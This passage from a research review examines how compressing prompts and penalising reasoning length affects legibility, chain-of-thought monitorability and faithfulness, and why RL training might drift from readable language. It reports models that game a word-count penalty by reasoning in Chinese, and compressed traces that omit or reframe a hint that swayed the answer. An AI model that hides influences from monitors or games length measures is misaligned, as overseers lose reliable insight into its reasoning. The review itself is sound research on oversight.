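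Schoen suspects that clean traces come from direct or inherited training on the text, while the critics credit a clear style at the start. The ReasoningGym results partly support both views. Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning tended to end up self-sufficient on tasks where it began that way (a rank correlation of 0.62), so the starting point seems to matter. But where the reasoning began vague, Yu and colleagues improved it by training the model on worked examples or rewarding the trace, and Schoen would count both as interventions.

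Each side has asked the other what evidence would change its mind. Neither has fully answered, but readers can infer from their arguments what that evidence might be.

Schoen should give up the idea that drift is the default if several developers trained capable models for a long time on outcomes alone and words kept their meanings in the models' reasoning. The developers would have to publish what they had trained the models on beforehand, because polished reasoning traces in that data could otherwise explain the result.

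The critics should stop treating o3 as an outlier if well-run training repeatedly gave words private meanings in models unrelated to OpenAI's. One sceptic wrote that even completely illegible OpenAI traces would not be enough without the same finding in other models.

Both sides could also learn from replacing o3's drifted words with plain English and letting the model continue. If accuracy didn't drop and the traces didn't get longer, developers would lose nothing by removing the words. OpenAI is in the best position to run this test because it doesn't release o3's raw traces to the public.

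## What happens when prompts and reasoning are shortened to save tokens?

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, so developers have a reason to shorten both what a model reads and what it writes. This puts a different kind of pressure on text. Ordinary prompt search and outcome-based training score a text only on its effect, whereas shortening methods also count its length:

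score = effect of the text − λ × number of tokens

The number λ sets the penalty for each token. English prose is penalized heavily because it contains many words that a reader could have guessed. The first cuts therefore lose little information, and they often leave something like a telegram.

### Deleting tokens from a prompt

One early method, Selective Context, uses a language model to find the guessable parts. It computes each token's *self-information*, −log₂ p(token | earlier tokens), and deletes the tokens with the lowest values. In "The meeting will take place on Friday", a model might give "place" a probability of 0.9 and "Friday" a probability of 0.1. Their self-information is then 0.15 and 3.3 bits, so the method deletes "place" first. Because the deleted words are predictable, a person can usually restore them.

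A predictable word can still be important, though. Jung and Kim (2023), in *Discrete Prompt Compression with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to judge tokens by their effect instead. It reads a prompt and decides for every token at once whether to keep it. The target model then answers both the original and the shortened prompt, and a measure called ROUGE-L compares the two answers. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, and it equals 1 when they are identical. The reward is

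R = fraction of tokens removed, if ROUGE-L is at least 0.9
R = −0.01 otherwise

One of their prompts was "Use the given data to calculate the median", followed by the list [2, 3, 7, 8, 10]. The program removed 9 of the 20 tokens, leaving "Use given data median [2 3 7 8 10]". The small target model answered 4.5 to the original and 5.5 to the short version, so under the training rule the reward would be −0.01. If the answers had stayed close, it would have been 0.45. (The median is 7, but the reward compares the answers with each other, so it doesn't matter that both are wrong.) A more cautious cut removed 3 of 41 tokens from a request to correct some grammar. The answer did not change, so the reward would be 0.07.

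The penalty is so small that training favours fairly risky cuts. A cut that removes 45% of the tokens and has a one-in-five chance of success gets an average reward of about 0.08, slightly more than the safe 7% cut.

Jung and Kim left fluency out of the reward, partly because Deng and colleagues had shown that ungrammatical prompts can work well. Their program nearly always deleted the ends of "Describe" and "Identify", along with full stops and the word "a". It deleted "not" only 4% of the time and almost never removed "Explain" or "numbers". "Identify the odd one out" became "Ident odd one", which most English speakers could reconstruct.

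The finding about full stops is surprising, since Melamed and colleagues found that a final full stop could matter more than any other token. The prompt layout may explain the difference. Jung and Kim's prompts always ended with the label "Output:", so the model did not predict its answer directly from the full stop.

The method removed an average of 24.6% of the tokens across two target models. For one of these models, GPT2-XL, ChatGPT picked the answers to the shortened prompts in 47% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. Selective Context scored 41% to 46% after similar cuts.

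### Keeping whole sentences

Prompts can be shortened much further when most of the input is irrelevant. *EFFCOMP* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026) shortens the documents that a search system retrieves to help a model answer a question. It ranks 30 documents by relevance, keeps the best ten, and selects individual sentences from those. In training, the program receives a larger reward for a correct answer when the selected text is shorter, and a larger penalty for a wrong answer when it has removed more text.

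The table compares EffComp with LLMLingua2, which deletes tokens. All the answers come from Gemma-2-9B, a small open model.

| Question set | Accuracy with all documents | LLMLingua2: accuracy (times shorter) | EffComp: accuracy (times shorter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 25.0% (5.4) | 36.3% (39.5) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 29.1% | 19.8% (5.5) | 25.0% (19.4) |
| Natural Questions | 30.1% | 23.8% (5.3) | 29.0% (14.1) |
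| TriviaQA | 77.4% | 72.9% (5.4) | 79.5% (49.6) |

These ratios are not comparable with Jung and Kim's 24.6%. EffComp is given the question before it cuts and can discard whole irrelevant documents, whereas nearly every content word in a short instruction matters. Accuracy sometimes rose, probably because the cuts removed distracting text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the target, accuracy on 500 HotpotQA questions rose from 28.0% to 45.0% when the text was shortened by a factor of 43.6.

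Tungsununtham and colleagues argue that keeping whole sentences leaves the text understandable even under extreme compression. They didn't test this with readers, but it is plausible, since every sentence comes unchanged from a document that a person could read. The risk is that needed sentences are left out. On HotpotQA, the selection dropped about 9% of the sentences needed to support an answer.

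### Rewriting text for a model

A rewriter can replace words as well as delete them, and ordinary summaries do this while staying readable. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) dropped the readability requirement in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*. They told models to write for another model, choosing the densest words from any language and replacing phrases with symbols or emoji. They call the result BabelTele.

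In one example, a long Chinese court judgment about a property sale shrank to about a page. One line reads "π&Δ1 sign K for 🏠", which means the buyer and the developer signed a contract for the flat. American law students write π for the plaintiff, Δ for the defendant and K for a contract, so a lawyer who reads Chinese could probably work out much of the page.

Zhu and colleagues gave university students ten long passages, each with three questions, in either the original or the BabelTele version. The students answered fewer questions correctly from the BabelTele version, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate.

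Kimi read GPT-5.4's BabelTele better than its own, so BabelTele does not seem to be private to the model that wrote it. On a larger set of reading questions, Kimi scored 93.0% from the original texts, 89.3% from GPT-5.4's rewrites and 68.7% from its own. GPT-5.4 tended to compress less, so its rewrites probably kept more of the content. The symbols and abbreviations the models share evidently come from human writing that they have all learned from.

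A model may also need to reason for longer to understand dense text, which reduces the money saved by shortening the input. A DeepSeek model wrote an average of 473 reasoning tokens per question when it read the originals and 2,493 when it read Kimi's rewrites.

### Replacing words with learned vectors

A language model converts each token into a *vector*, a long list of numbers, before processing it. Learned-vector methods skip the tokens and adjust a handful of vectors directly, or train a model to produce them, until the target model responds much as it would to the full text. Two well-known examples are gist tokens, which condense an instruction, and AutoCompressors, which condense long documents.

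The resulting vectors don't have to match any word in the vocabulary, so a person can't expand them into ordinary text. Someone who knows English can work out "Ident odd one", and someone who knows Chinese and some law can follow the court summary. Jung and Kim point out that learned vectors work only with the model they were trained for, and that the training usually requires access to that model's internals, which companies rarely give to customers.

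Models can also reason in vectors, which, unlike a drifted trace, leave no words to study. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that such designs limit what an overseer can see even without any optimization pressure.

### Making reasoning shorter

Developers have several ways to push a model toward shorter reasoning traces during reinforcement learning. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them.

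| Method | Reward for a response |
|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | 1 if the answer is correct after cutting the response off at L tokens, otherwise 0 |
| L1 | Correctness − α × (distance from a target length given in the prompt) |
| Group length penalty | Correctness + β × (0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)) |

In the group method, "shortest" and "longest" are relative to the other responses to the same question. If three correct responses have 400, 600 and 800 tokens, they get length terms of 0.5β, 0 and −0.5β. A wrong answer never gets a bonus for being short. ThinkPrune puts no further pressure on responses to be shorter once they fit within the limit, whereas the group method does so as long as responses differ in length.

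How a penalty measures length also matters. Lewis-Lim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which models responded to a penalty on word count by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese has no spaces between words and a simple counter would find very few. The language mixing in R1-Zero had a different cause.

Other methods shorten the examples a model learns from. *TokenSkip* (2025) trains a model to leave out unimportant tokens at a rate the user chooses. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025) reports that this can remove tokens the model needs to end its reasoning. For its own training examples, it had DeepSeek shorten traces only by removing words, and banned reordering, abbreviations and new symbols. Those rules also happen to keep the text close to something a person could expand. The simplest option is to ask for terse notes in the prompt, for instance with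 a limit of five words per step.

Shorter reasoning is sometimes more accurate. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), models answered each question several times. The shortest traces were 25% to 50% shorter than randomly chosen ones, and on mathematics benchmarks their answers were more accurate by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on average. This doesn't mean that forcing a model to be brief will help, because a model may write more when it is confused, and picking the shortest attempt then filters out the failures. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that accuracy peaks at a length that depends on the task, so a length penalty could help a model that writes too much and harm one that is already near its peak.

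In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used stronger pressure, training GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with a penalty for responses longer than the group's median. The penalty applied only when every response in the group was correct. They then had GPT-5.6-Luna rate the traces for monitorability from 0 to 4, using the rubric of Emmons and colleagues.

| | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
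|---|---|---|---|
| Median trace length, science questions (tokens) | 681 | 315 | 230 |
| Accuracy, science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 50.4% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| Accuracy, general questions (MMLU-Pro) | 78.6% | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy, competition mathematics (AIME) | 77.9% | 60.8% | 58.8% |
| Monitorability rating, science questions | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |

Anwar and colleagues call the effect on performance slight. That fits the first two sets of questions but not the mathematics problems, where the model lost 19 points. The training did not include those problems, so the model had apparently learned to be brief even where it needed to write more.

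### Can anyone still follow the shortened reasoning?

The monitorability rating in the table is the square root of legibility times coverage. A trace with a perfect 4 for legibility and about 3 for coverage would score 3.48, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean the wording became harder to read.

The printed examples suggest that missing steps are the main problem. One multiple-choice question asked which of ten statements about neural networks was true. The compressed trace went straight from a remark that many of the statements were false to the conclusion that H was true. It is readable, but it gives no reason for rejecting the other nine. The trace for a physics problem included the fact that an atom could pass through several intermediate states, but it covered only one of them. Further training can restore part of the lost monitorability while keeping most of the token savings.

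Shorter reasoning traces can also be less useful to a reader. In tests by Roytburg and colleagues, Magistral-Small wrote some of the shortest traces and ranked last of 12 models at helping weaker models finish a problem, while Kimi-K2-Thinking wrote some of the longest and ranked first. The ranking stayed fairly similar after they adjusted for length, so length was not the whole explanation.

However, participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning repetitive and poorly structured, and struggled to form a coherent picture of it. They also had trouble with abrupt jumps between steps. Moderate shortening might therefore help human readers if it removes the repetition but keeps the steps.

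Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three open models of up to 8 billion parameters to reason briefly, then added a cue to the input and tested whether an automated monitor could still tell from the reasoning trace when the cue had changed the answer. They scored the monitor from 0 to 1, based on how well it caught influenced answers and avoided false alarms.

When the cue was a user's opinion, the score never fell by more than 0.08, even when traces were up to 70% shorter. A model may need only a sentence to admit that kind of influence. The results were worse for medical questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a certain answer. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less, but Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 under the tightest L1 limit, 512 tokens.

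The traces that failed were in ordinary English. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the hint and gave a clinical argument for the same answer. Qwen3-4B more often presented the hint as agreeing with its own conclusion, in lines such as "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C)". The amount by which training had shortened a model's traces predicted the loss better than their final length did. For example, one model scored 0.49 even though its traces were longer than those of a model that scored 0.83.

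Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness by checking how much a model's trace helped other models predict its answers to similar questions. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the trained models gave less consistent answers. Before training, Olmo3-7B based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on glucose. Afterwards, it still named glucose as the main factor in its traces, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. A reader would understand these traces easily but still predict the model's behaviour badly. In one setting, traces became 65% shorter and faithfulness improved, so shortening traces does not always make them less faithful.

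### Does an efficient code have to look random?

Information theory seems to imply that shortening text to save tokens will inevitably make it unreadable. If a reader can guess part of a message, the sender could have used fewer symbols. A perfectly compressed message therefore has no guessable parts and looks random to anyone without the decoder.

This is correct for ideal compression, but it may not apply to text that is far from ideal. A token drawn from a vocabulary of V tokens can carry at most log₂ V bits, which is 17 bits for Llama-3-8B, with its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Under that model, the original passages used by Zhu and colleagues had a perplexity of 9.6, or 3.3 bits per token, and the BabelTele versions had a perplexity of 177, or 7.5 bits. The BabelTele text was less than halfway to the limit, even though its writers had been told to make it as dense as possible.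 Its true density is probably even lower, because some of the perplexity comes from the unfamiliar format.

Much of the saving also comes from leaving things out. Zhu and colleagues report nearly unchanged performance with texts at 28% of their original length. At 7.5 bits per token, such a text would carry about 2.1 bits per original token, down from 3.3. The rewrite must then have lost some detail, even if the test questions didn't depend on it. EffComp and the shortened reasoning traces rely even more on omission, and the text that remains is mostly ordinary language.

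The theory also assumes that the sender already has the content and only needs to transmit it. A model writing a reasoning trace is still working out the answer, so it may need the intermediate steps no matter how efficiently it could encode them.

Nor does strange text have to be efficient, as the overlong codes in the experiments by Chaabouni and colleagues showed.

The argument would matter more if training adjusted the model that reads the text as well as the text itself. The models in these experiments learned to read mainly from human writing, so they are less accurate or need more reasoning when the text is a very dense code. A writer model and a reader model trained together under a strict length penalty could learn a denser code.

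## What drives the drift, and is the cause the same in every case?

In all four cases, a program scores text for its effect without checking whether a person can read it. This allows unreadable text, but it doesn't explain why a search or a training run would produce it. Some of the proposed explanations are derivations, which depend on their assumptions. Others rest on measurements, mostly in small models.

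### Do unreadable solutions outnumber readable ones?

For prompt search, part of the explanation is that only a tiny fraction of possible prompts are ordinary prose. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰, or about 2²⁹⁹, 20-token prompts. Suppose ordinary prose has a perplexity of 16, as if a writer had 16 equally likely options for each token. Then about 16²⁰, or 2⁸⁰, of those prompts are ordinary prose. Suppose also that one prompt in 2⁶⁰ gets the desired response, regardless of fluency.

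| | All prompts | Prompts that work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 2⁸⁰ | 2²⁰ |
| Everything else | about 2²⁹⁹ | about 2²³⁹ |

The unreadable solutions outnumber the readable ones by a factor of 2²¹⁹, or roughly 10⁶⁶. A program that picked a working prompt at random would almost never pick a readable one, even though about a million exist. For a harder goal that only one string in 2¹⁰⁰ achieves, there would probably be no readable solution.

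The assumption that fluency makes no difference is doubtful. Models learned from human text, so "Describe the star formation process" works because of what it means, and prose should succeed far more often than random tokens. But even if every prose prompt worked, and only one random string in 2⁶⁰ did, there would be 2¹⁵⁹ unreadable solutions for each readable one. The rate of one in 2⁶⁰ is also only an assumption, and if random strings work much more rarely than that, unreadable solutions could stop outnumbering readable ones.

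The result of a search also depends on where it starts, because the search changes the text one swap at a time. Melamed and colleagues found that searches starting from GPT-4's readable guess got closer to the original prompt than cold starts did on 90% of prompts. One original prompt asked for a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform. GPT-4's guess contained most of that wording, and the search garbled both ends but kept "data model for a driver on a car" in the middle. A prompt picked at random from all the working ones would almost never contain that phrase.

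Counting single-token swaps fits the procedure better. A 20-token prompt has about 640,000 possible swaps. If 16 tokens would read naturally at each position, only about 320 swaps, or one in 2,000, keep the prompt readable. Most swaps that improve the objective will then make the prompt less readable, unless a readable swap is at least 2,000 times as likely to help as an unreadable one.

The count matters much less for reasoning traces, because the model writes its own attempts. A string of 20 random tokens might have a probability near 2⁻²⁹⁹, so a model that wrote a billion responses during training would almost certainly never produce it. Training can reinforce only what the model already writes sometimes, so any drift has to pass through text that the model is at least somewhat likely to write.

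### When does reward outweigh habit?

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty sets the reward against the habits of the reference model. It maximizes

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the ideal result gives each response y the probability

p(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

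Here ref(y) is the response's probability under the reference model, r(y) is its reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof rewrites the objective as β log Z − β × KL(model ‖ p). Z doesn't depend on the model, and a KL divergence can't be negative, so the best possible model matches p exactly.

Imagine a programming task where the reward is the share of tests that the code passes. A response with an odd trace passes every test and earns 1, but the reference model would write it only once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶). A response with a plain trace passes nine tests out of ten and earns 0.9, and the reference model would write it once in a thousand attempts (10⁻³). After training, the ratio between them is

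p(odd) / p(plain) = (10⁻⁶ / 10⁻³) × exp(0.1/β) = 0.001 × exp(0.1/β)

The two are equally likely when β = 0.1 / ln 1000, or about 0.0145. The odd response wins only below that value.

| β | Result in the ideal case |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | The plain response is about 135 times as likely |
| 0.0145 | Equal |
| 0.01 | The odd response is about 22 times as likely |
| 0.001 | The odd response is about 10⁴⁰ times as likely |

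DeepSeek used a weight of 0.001 for R1-Zero, although it also kept updating the reference model. The ratio in the last row applies at the end point of training, which a real run may never reach. The model has to write an odd response before training can reward it, and with 16 attempts per visit, a one-in-a-million response would appear about once in 62,500 visits to the same question.

An odd response that beats one plain response may still be rare overall. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a condition for one strategy to take over almost completely. Suppose a strategy has a probability of ν under the reference model and earns at least Δ more than every other strategy. It takes a share of at least 1 − ε if

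Δ/β ≥ ln [(1 − ν)(1 − ε) / (νε)]

For a strategy that starts at one in a million and has a lead of 0.1, this guarantees a share of 90% once β falls to about 0.006.

If the rewards are equal, the exponential terms cancel and the plain response stays 1,000 times as likely at any β. Ties are common because outcome-based training often scores answers only as right or wrong. In an example from Dymetman, a model has three correct outputs with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%. As β approaches zero, the probability of a wrong output falls to zero and the three correct outputs double to 20%, 44% and 36%, so their proportions stay the same.

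Right-or-wrong scoring also gives a more reliable trace less of an advantage than one might expect. Suppose the odd trace always leads to the right answer and the plain one does so nine times out of ten. The ideal model multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, including those that follow the plain trace, so for small β the plain trace remains about 900 times as likely as the odd one. This favours the critics in the dispute over o3, who expect models to keep a clear style when nothing in the reward discourages it.

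Real models can fall short of this ideal. Dymetman points out that without a penalty, any mixture of correct outputs gets the full score, so the reward gives no reason to keep the original proportions. With a very small penalty, a model that can't match the ideal distribution will lose variety in exchange for slightly higher accuracy. Dymetman compares a candidate that is 93% correct and close to the original proportions with one that is 98% correct but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. When β is small enough, the second candidate scores better. That single output could still be readable, so a model can lose variety without becoming less legible.

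The penalty also limits the damage when the answer checker makes mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the penalty pulls the model back toward the reference, so training settles at a balance point instead of collapsing completely. But if the checker is unreliable enough, that point moves ever closer to collapse as β shrinks.

Plain reward training without a penalty may even strengthen existing habits. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the ratio between two outcomes changes in an idealized model of training:

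rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

where p is an outcome's current probability and a its advantage. Suppose two wordings always lead to the right answer and have probabilities of 30% and 10%, while the remaining 60% of responses are wrong. Both wordings have an advantage of 0.6, but the right-hand side is 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12, so the more common wording pulls ahead. In a small grid world with several equally good destinations, Sinha and colleagues found that standard group-based training mostly settled on one.

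Language mixing may be a case of a language model becoming harder to read by returning to old habits. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites evidence that group-based training makes reasoning revert to a model's dominant language. Someone who reads only the language of the prompt can't read the reasoning after such a switch. In one small model, rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero. A reward for consistency restored it without lowering accuracy, so the switch was evidently not needed to get the answers right.

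### Can useless words spread by chance?

R1-Zero was trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that when only the final answer earns a reward, GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit. A stray word such as "illusions" in a correct response therefore gets as much credit as the decisive step of the reasoning.

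It doesn't follow that useless words steadily become more common. Say the model writes "illusions" at some point with a probability of 10%, and the word has no effect on the answer. A model computes a word's probability from an internal score. When the model writes the word, training changes that score in proportion to 0.9 times the advantage, A. When the model writes something else, the change is −0.1 times A. Because the word is irrelevant, A has the same average in both situations, and the expected change is

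0.1 × 0.9A − 0.9 × 0.1A = 0

Training pushes the word up in successful responses that contain it, but it also pushes the word down in successful responses that don't.

The average update is zero, but individual updates still move the word's score up or down. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) shows that a token with little influence gets a noisy signal that depends mostly on the other tokens in the response. The word's score then takes a random walk. After 10,000 random pushes of equal size, it is typically about 100 pushes from where it started, whereas 10,000 pushes in one direction would move it the full 10,000.

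The random pushes are also weakest for words the model almost never writes. For a word with probability q, the typical squared push is proportional to q(1 − q), which is 0.09 at 10% but about 0.000001 at one in a million. Chance is therefore more likely to shift the balance between wordings the model already uses than to introduce an odd new one. If two wordings start out nearly equal, the effect that Sinha and colleagues describe could then turn a chance lead into a lasting preference. These conclusions are derived, and none of the three papers measures whether odd words spread this way in reasoning traces.

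Training can consistently reinforce a useless word if the word tends to occur in responses that succeed for some other reason. Being common on easy questions isn't enough, because GRPO compares attempts at the same question. The case for vestigial reasoning rests on correlations of this kind. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes results from the loan experiment in which the secret rule could depend on an attribute such as net income. Training tended to make the model mention the attribute more often when using it correlated with correct decisions at the start, and less often when using it correlated with wrong ones, as under a rule that approved only applicants with negative net income.

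Random rewards test the role of chance more directly. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a coin flip decided whether each response got a reward during training. The expected advantage was therefore zero for every response, yet the models still changed because of *clipping*, a common limit on how much a single update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Chen and colleagues found that clipping made the models' outputs more predictable, and *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same effect in a broad set of model families.

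These results suggest that noise can push a model toward text it was already likely to produce, although neither study measured readability. The effect also depends on the training settings. Sullivan and Koller's experiments on language drift used a version of GRPO that lets a token's probability rise by 28% per update but fall by only 20%, so their runs may have suppressed rare wordings less than a standard run would.

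### Brevity, adapting partners and inherited text

A length penalty can break a tie between two correct responses. If a plain trace loses 0.1 in reward because it is longer, the reward gap is the same as in the programming example, and an odd but shorter trace is favoured once β falls below 0.0145. A plain trace as short as the odd one would keep its original advantage, so the penalty helps odd wording only where it takes fewer tokens than any plain wording that works equally well.

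Pressure for brevity can also exist without an explicit penalty. One of OpenAI's experimental models dropped words such as "the" and "is" from its reasoning. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests that some responses had run out of space or time before they reached an answer and so earned no reward. Sullivan and Koller limited responses to 256 tokens, which could have had a similar effect, but they didn't test this.

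When two agents learn together, they can swap the meanings of words without losing reward. The best direct evidence that this matters is that human understanding rose six points when Lazaridou and colleagues used a fixed listener. With 400 choices per speaker, however, chance alone could produce a gap nearly that large.

A reasoning model is in a similar position because it writes a trace and then reads it to produce an answer, and training adjusts both skills. If a model started to write "aggregator" for "grader" and also learned to read it that way, its answers would be as good as before. One model Sullivan and Koller trained confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. They count this as a change in what the words refer to, but a single example from a one-billion-parameter model could also be an ordinary mistake.

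Odd text can also come from supervised fine-tuning on an earlier model's traces. If the word "illusions" appears once in every 1,000 tokens of those traces, a model that imitates them perfectly will use it just as often. On average, outcome-based training neither raises nor lowers the frequency of an irrelevant word, but imitation moves it toward the rate in the examples.

Sullivan and Koller prove that supervised fine-tuning can cause only a limited amount of drift. But the limit depends on the training examples, so it can be very high if another model wrote them in an odd style. The new model also learns to write in that style. If imitation raises the probability of the odd response in the programming example from one in a million to one in a thousand, that response starts out as likely as the plain one, and even a tiny reward advantage makes it more likely at any β.

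### Does reinforcement learning stay close to its starting point?

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal give the best evidence against a general tendency to drift. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Some copies learned from fixed examples, while others used GRPO with a reward only for success and no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO copies kept more of their old skills and had moved less from the original model, measured by KL divergence.

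Shenfeld and colleagues then compared four training methods on the science questions to find out why.

| | Learns from successes only | Learns from successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the model's own current responses | Small movement | Small movement |
| Trains on responses from elsewhere | Larger movement | Larger movement |

The outcome depended on whether the model learned from its own responses. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and finds that the KL penalty was not the reason. In its experiments, responses generated once by the initial model were not enough, but generating new ones in each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting.

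Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, for an idealized form of training with right-or-wrong rewards, that the model ends up at the nearest distribution with only correct answers. This agrees with Dymetman's result for a vanishing KL penalty but conflicts with Sinha and colleagues' prediction that the most common correct outcome keeps gaining probability. The two proofs idealize the training steps differently. The conflict matters little for legibility, because both imply that a plain wording that starts out much more likely than the alternatives stays more likely if it earns the same reward.

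These findings weaken the claim that drift is the default, but they don't refute Schoen's version of it, in which ordinary words change their meaning. KL divergence averages over all of a model's output, so a handful of words with new meanings would hardly affect it. Shenfeld and colleagues found that GRPO changes a model less than training on outside examples does, but it could still change the wording. They also say they don't know whether the result holds for frontier models.

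Even the nearest solution can be far from what a model already does. Sullivan and Koller argue that a model drifts when it can't yet do the task and has to discover new behaviour, which can bring new ways of writing with it. They used reinforcement learning to train three small models on grade-school mathematics, then compared the legibility of their traces with those of copies fine-tuned on worked solutions. A negative score means that the traces from reinforcement learning were harder for other models to follow.

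| Model | Correct before training (first or last answer) | Correct after reinforcement learning | Legibility compared with fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 |

The untrained models kept inventing and answering new questions after the one they were given, so Sullivan and Koller counted both the first and the last answer. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement on the scored answer came from learning to stop. It was also the only model whose traces did not become harder to follow. The gaps for Llama and Gemma remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy.

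The pattern fits their hypothesis, but three models and one set of problems are weak evidence, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its skill at mathematics. The study also compared the copies trained with reinforcement learning to fine-tuned copies rather than to the untrained models, so some of the gap may come from the fine-tuned copies learning to write clearly from the worked solutions rather than from reinforcement learning making the other copies less clear.

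The two studies are compatible where they overlap, since all the language-model experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues used Qwen2.5, the family in which Sullivan and Koller found practically no drift. Running both sets of measurements on Llama and Gemma would show whether training on a model's own responses also keeps the model close to its starting point when the task is new.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that outcome-based training permits unlimited drift. They construct a series of models that more and more often write the least human-like trace possible, followed by the right answer. Each model scores at least as well as the starting model, so the reward doesn't rule it out, but the proof doesn't show that training would lead to it. The paper's measure of drift also grows without limit when a model stops writing things that people might write. A model that gave the same plain English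 explanation every time would therefore count as having drifted infinitely far.

### Causes by case

The four cases share a score that leaves out the human reader, but the push away from ordinary text has different sources.

| Cause | Prompts found by search | Messages between agents trained together | Reasoning traces under outcome-based training | Shortened prompts and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
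| Unreadable solutions outnumber readable ones | Strong by calculation; experiments show that the starting text also matters | Strong by calculation for agents that start without English | Weak, because the model rarely tries text it finds unlikely | Weak when the method starts from ordinary text |
| Odd text earns a higher score | Measured: garbled prompts often beat readable guesses | Measured: drifted messages work better with the trained listener | Possible, but right-or-wrong rewards give it little advantage | Measured, where shorter text scores higher |
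| Chance | Affects which garbled prompt the search finds | Affects which code a pair settles on | Derived; no direct measurement for odd words | Little evidence |
| Pressure for brevity | None if the prompt length is fixed | Only if length has a cost | Only with a length penalty or a token limit | Main cause |
| The reader adapts to the writer | None, because the target model is fixed | Main cause, with some direct evidence | Plausible, because the model reads its own traces | Only if the reader is also in training |
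| Imitation of earlier odd text | None | Little evidence | Suspected for GPT-5 | Possible if models learn from shortened traces |

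## Does tying a model to human language keep its text readable?

Developers can try to stop the drift by putting human language back into the training. They can reward fluent text, keep showing the model human examples, or penalize it for diverging from an earlier copy of itself. Old experiments with small translation models are some of the most informative, because a program could compare each message with what a human had written.

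### English as the middle step in a translation

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had two models translate in relay. A sender translated a French sentence into English, and a receiver translated that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations of talks. They then trained together on picture captions that exist in all three languages. The sender's reward rose with the receiver's probability of producing the correct German, and the receiver learned to translate whatever the sender wrote. Lee and colleagues kept the English captions out of this joint training and used them only to measure drift.

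BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. When training used reward alone, the German BLEU score rose from 16.3 to 24.5 and the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and repeated "table" five more times. The receiver still produced a sensible German sentence about an older man in a black shirt. One sender used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions that mention a child, although nothing in its training data linked the two words.

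Lee and colleagues then added two terms to the sender's reward:

reward = log p(German | message) + β × log p(message) + γ × log p(picture | message)

The β term comes from a language model and rewards fluency, much like the fluency penalty on searched prompts. The γ term comes from a model that matches captions to pictures, and it rewards messages that fit the right picture. Lee and colleagues call this *visual grounding*.

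| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the receiver learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Reward for the German alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| With a language model | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| With both | 24.8 | 28.1 |

The German improved along with the English, perhaps because the receiver had started out with human English and had less to relearn.

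The language model accounted for most of the improvement, but it mainly restored the text's form. Lee and colleagues checked how often the sender produced a word that appeared in the human translation, this time on the talks.

| Type of word | Reward alone | With a language model | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stops | 36% | 84% | 88% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
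| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

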